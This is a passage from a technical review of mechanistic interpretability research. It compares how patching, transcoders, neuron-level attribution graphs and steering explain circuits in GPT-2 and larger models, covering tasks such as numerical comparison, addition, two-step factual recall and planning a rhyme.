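Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should continue with a number above 32. They scored the model by

Σ_{y>YY} p_y − Σ_{y≤YY} p_y

where YY is the last two digits of the start year and p_y is the probability of the two-digit ending y. The score runs from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

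The patching experiments use partner sentences in which the start year ends in 01. When a component receives 01 instead of the real year, it no longer helps rule out end years that are too early, so the score falls if the component matters.

The circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend from the final position to the start year and copy it forward, much as mover heads do, but they deliver an input to the computation rather than the answer. The MLP layers then do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) make the years after the start year more likely. Layer 11 does this for roughly the first 50 of them, which limits how long the war can last, and layer 8 acts mostly through the other three layers. When only the circuit's connections carried the real year and everything else received 01, the model kept 89.5% of its score. When the circuit's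 connections received 01 and everything else carried the real year, the score fell to −36.6%.

No single neuron in these layers can do the comparison. A neuron's direct contribution to the logit of year y is

a(YY) · d_y

where a(YY) is its activation for that start year and d_y is a fixed number for each possible ending. A different start year can make this pattern stronger or weaker but cannot move the cutoff. Several neurons can do so together. As an invented example, one neuron might raise every year after 40 and be active for start years in the thirties, while another raises every year after 70 and is active for start years in the sixties. In layer 10, the ten most important of 3,072 neurons added up to a rough version of greater-than, and including more of them sharpened it.

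GPT-2 small uses nearly the same circuit for other ranges, such as the prices of luxury goods. It also misapplies the circuit, predicting a later year even when the sentence says that something "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17". Hanna and colleagues could not determine whether the MLP layers represent the order of numbers in general or have memorised which years come after which.

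### The same task through a transcoder

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) had already used single-layer transcoders to re-examine this circuit. Ameisen and colleagues kept the core of that paper's procedure for tracing connections between features and extended it to CLTs.

Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely outputs, the team took the 16 features with the strongest edges to it. The team then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible ending.

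Some of the features resemble parts of a greater-than mechanism. One of the most influential is active just before the larger years in lists of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. But its effect hardly depends on the start year. It promotes endings above 60 even when the war began in 1790, so it amounts to a bias toward large numbers.

Other features have an effect over a much narrower range of start years than the neurons did. One has an effect only for start years from 6 to 14, where it promotes endings from about 10 to 30 and suppresses larger ones. Another has an effect only when the start year is 11. Goodfire compares such features to lookups for special cases. A prompt about 1745 would presumably reveal a different set.

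The team also found features with no clear counterpart in the original study. One promotes even endings and suppresses odd ones when the start year is odd. It was the sixth most influential feature for the output "20", although being even doesn't make a year later. In ordinary text, this feature is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. Another feature promotes multiples of five. A third promotes small numbers after small start years, which looks like the opposite of the task but may help keep the end year close to the start year, as layer 11 does in the original account.

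Both studies used GPT-2 small, so model size cannot explain these differences. The narrow features and apparently irrelevant heuristics in Haiku's graphs are therefore only weak evidence that large models compute differently.

It is less clear which part of the method is responsible. CLT training favours sparse features, but Goodfire also chose its features from a single prompt, which would favour features specific to 1711. Averaging over many start years might give a result closer to the original. Goodfire relied on attributions without intervening on the features, so it is uncertain how much GPT-2 depends on the parity feature. The calculated effects of several features did not match the text on which those features were most active. The analysis covered only features at the final position, so it did not examine the part of the circuit that fetches the start year.

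### Circles that turn into lookup tables

Sparse dictionaries may tend more generally to turn continuous structure into separate cases. In their August 2025 report on replications of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, using addition as their example. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) presents evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task show lookup table features instead.

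A simplified case shows how both descriptions could arise from one computation. Suppose a model represents a number's last digit as an angle, with 36 degrees for each unit. The digit 6 is then at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one and a half turns and points in the same direction as 180 degrees, the angle for 5. The model can find the direction of the sum from the coordinates of the two numbers, using

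cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching rule for the sine. One rule covers all hundred pairs of digits, so the model needs no table.

A transcoder can keep few features active by giving each pair of digits its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. The outputs are correct, but the dictionary doesn't represent that 6 lies between 5 and 7, or that all the pairs follow the same rule. Training rewards the transcoder for preserving information but not geometry.

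This weakens Lindsey and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the graph for 36+59, that Haiku has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. A model that rotated angles could produce the same graph. Steering doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because replacing one pair of digits with another should change the last digit of the answer under both. The separate pathway for the approximate size of the sum may also be compatible with a helix, which has a coordinate that rises steadily as well as one that goes round.

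GPT-2 small has similar structure. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the input to the MLP layers in two dimensions, the start years lay in order around a curve. Goodfire's features each cover a short range of years, roughly as one would expect if a transcoder had cut such a curve into pieces. But the curve may not matter much for the task. Removing the dimensions that contained it had little effect on GPT-2's performance, and erasing the linearly extractable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

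Part of the difficulty is that an attribution graph traces how a model adds 57 and 39, but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. Results like Kantamneni and Tegmark's usually come from studying many related prompts together. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest merging graphs from many prompts, or training replacement models that preserve the relations between inputs.

### Circuits made of neurons

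Researchers can also keep the attribution graph but change its nodes. Arora and colleagues use the model's own MLP neurons, which need no training and leave no reconstruction error, so their graphs have no error nodes. Like the Anthropic team, they hold attention weights fixed, so their graphs also don't show how the model computes those weights.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's behaviour.

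Neurons looked worse in earlier work for two reasons. That work measured the output of an MLP layer, which mixes the layer's neurons together, and circuits built from the neurons' own activations are about 100 times smaller. It also used a noisier method to estimate each unit's effect. Using activations and a less noisy method, Arora and colleagues found that neurons matched the features of sparse autoencoders, but they did not run the same comparison with CLTs.

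The researchers then repeated the Dallas case from Haiku on the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained as an assistant. The trace gave 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these by hand into six groups that match the ones in Haiku's graph, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Because they chose and grouped the neurons knowing what Haiku's graph contained, the match is less striking.

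Steering gives better evidence. Changing the activity of any group of neurons except the one for the word "state" changed the model's answer in a way that fit the group's meaning. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made Llama name the capitals of other states. On 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron could usually make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

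The step from Dallas through Texas therefore does not depend on a CLT or on anything specific to Haiku. But 257 neurons are too many for a person to interpret easily, and in both studies people created the groups that make the diagram readable.

### One method on models of different sizes

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) gave other researchers a library for making attribution graphs of open models. They can use it to compare different models while keeping the method roughly the same.

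Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, also takes the two-step route. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it activates "Texas" features and then features for saying "Austin". Its graph also has shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. The graph probably comes from the library's initial release, which used single-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. If so, the cross-layer features of a CLT, which could create such a shortcut, cannot have created Gemma's. This does not establish that Haiku has one.

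The two-step route therefore also appears outside production models. Its absence from the GPT-2 catalogue may have more to do with the tasks researchers chose, since the IOI prompt already contains the answer.

Graphs of small models also show mechanisms that are not among the published Haiku cases. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model has features that mark subjects and the ends of clauses. It uses them on fragments like "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Intervening on these features changes how the model continues the sentence.

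Lindsey and colleagues compared model sizes more directly by measuring how many features languages share in Haiku and in a smaller model, presumably 18L. They took paragraphs on many topics with translations into French and Chinese and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer, they measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

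In both models, the middle layers shared the most features across languages, while the first and last layers were specific to each language. Haiku shared more than the smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet. A larger dictionary is unlikely to explain this, because features tend to become narrower as a CLT grows, which should reduce the overlap. Haiku's size could explain it, but the models may also have seen different amounts of French and Chinese in training.

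Haiku still processes English differently from other languages. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations, and outputs in other languages depend more on features for saying a word in that language. Applying the same method to two models can therefore reveal a difference of degree, here in how abstract their features are, without any evidence that the larger model uses a different kind of circuit.

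The graph in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card differs from the Haiku graphs in both the model and the type of dictionary, so it doesn't extend this comparison to a newer model.

### Planning a rhyme in Haiku

Planning is the clearest candidate for a mechanism that production models have and GPT-2 small lacks. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, reaching the end of the line before looking for a word that rhymes and makes sense.

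The attribution graph for "rabbit" instead leads back to the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activate features at that line break for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible final words. These features promote others for saying "rabbit" at the end of the line.

The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

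Haiku's plan for the final word matters at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature, one token at a time, affected the final word only there. When "rabbit" or "green" was injected into 25 randomly chosen poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases, usually writing a line that fit the word. After a first line about moonlight, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes.

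This is strong evidence that features at the line break can control both the last word and the words leading up to it. It doesn't show how often Haiku plans when no one intervenes. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the CLT may have missed the plan, or there may not have been one.

### Does planning appear with size?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write suitable text before that word. The paper traces both in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using single-layer transcoders for every model.

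The simplest test requires planning only two words. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Performance improved with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed. In that model, "accountant" features activate article-choosing features that promote "an".

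When Hanna and Ameisen ablated the planning features, "an" became less likely. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, amplifying these features fivefold on prompts the models got wrong greatly improved their answers, while amplifying random features did not. The medium-sized models therefore have part of the mechanism but often fail to activate enough of it. This comparison isolates the effect of size about as well as any in the literature, because the model family, method and task all stay the same.

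Rhyming gave a different result. The largest Qwen3 model traced rhymed about 60% of the time, but its usual circuit is closer to the improvisation that researchers had expected to find in Haiku. Near the end of the second line, features for approaching the end of a line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound to match. Steering that sound toward a new rhyme often changed the final word, but the lines written under steering did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, so there was little sign of backward planning.

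In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activity over first lines that end in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the residual stream at a single token. This changed the rhyme in all 23 models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

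In the test for backward planning, each model filled in the missing last word of a second line it had written, without seeing the first line. If a model had been writing toward "trick", for example, its line "And stood for years, enduring every" should suit that word. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict.

The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while they checked whether its line suited the new rhyme, and strong steering might produce the rhyme even after an unsuitable line. Maar and colleagues removed the steering and the first line, which makes a small influence on the earlier words easier to detect. Their result supports some backward planning in small models, but a model could produce it without choosing a specific word like "rabbit" at the line break.

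The position at which steering works matters for the same reason. Steering at the last word of the first line may simply make the model treat "pain" as if it were "sick". The model could then look back at that word whenever it needs the rhyme, without having planned ahead. Steering at the line break, where Haiku's plan was found, had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

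### Patching the rhyme in larger models

Ma and Rui used patching to test both positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. For instance, they replaced a model's activity on a line ending in "fright" with its activity on the same line ending in "fear", and checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear".

Patching the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, patching the last word worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break then started to work, and at its best layer it produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. In Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

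The models often contained information about the upcoming rhyme word without using it. Ma and Rui trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read that word from a model's activity. In the largest model of each family, the word was much easier to read at the line break than at the next token. From the probes alone, one would have concluded that all three of these models plan the rhyme at the line break.

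Size alone cannot explain this form of planning, because Gemma2 9B has it and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Size may still matter within a family, since the Gemma-3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters showed no effect at the line break. It is unknown what distinguishes the Gemma models that do show an effect. None of these experiments included GPT-2 small, but it would be surprising if that model had a plan like Haiku's, because the smallest Qwen3 model is several times larger and could not even plan for "an".

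The explanation from patching also looks much more like the GPT-2 circuits than the Haiku graph does. Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that attend from the line break to the last word. Patching any one of these heads had no measurable effect. Patching only the information that all five carried from the last word produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing the whole residual stream. Patching five randomly chosen heads had no effect. These results come from only five prompt pairs, so the exact share is uncertain.

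In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme from the end of the first line to later words. On four couplets, patching these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. Later MLP layers turn the heads' output into particular words.

All these heads act like mover heads, but they move information about a sound instead of a name. Something must also carry the rhyme from "grab it" to the line break in Haiku, and it may be similar heads. Haiku's published graph shows features at both positions, but it includes the heads' effects in the edges instead of showing the heads separately. The difference in method could therefore fully explain why the Gemma results name a few heads while the Haiku results show groups of features. Running both methods on Gemma-3-27B would test this directly. If both methods describe the same mechanism, head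 loadings should identify the same five heads.
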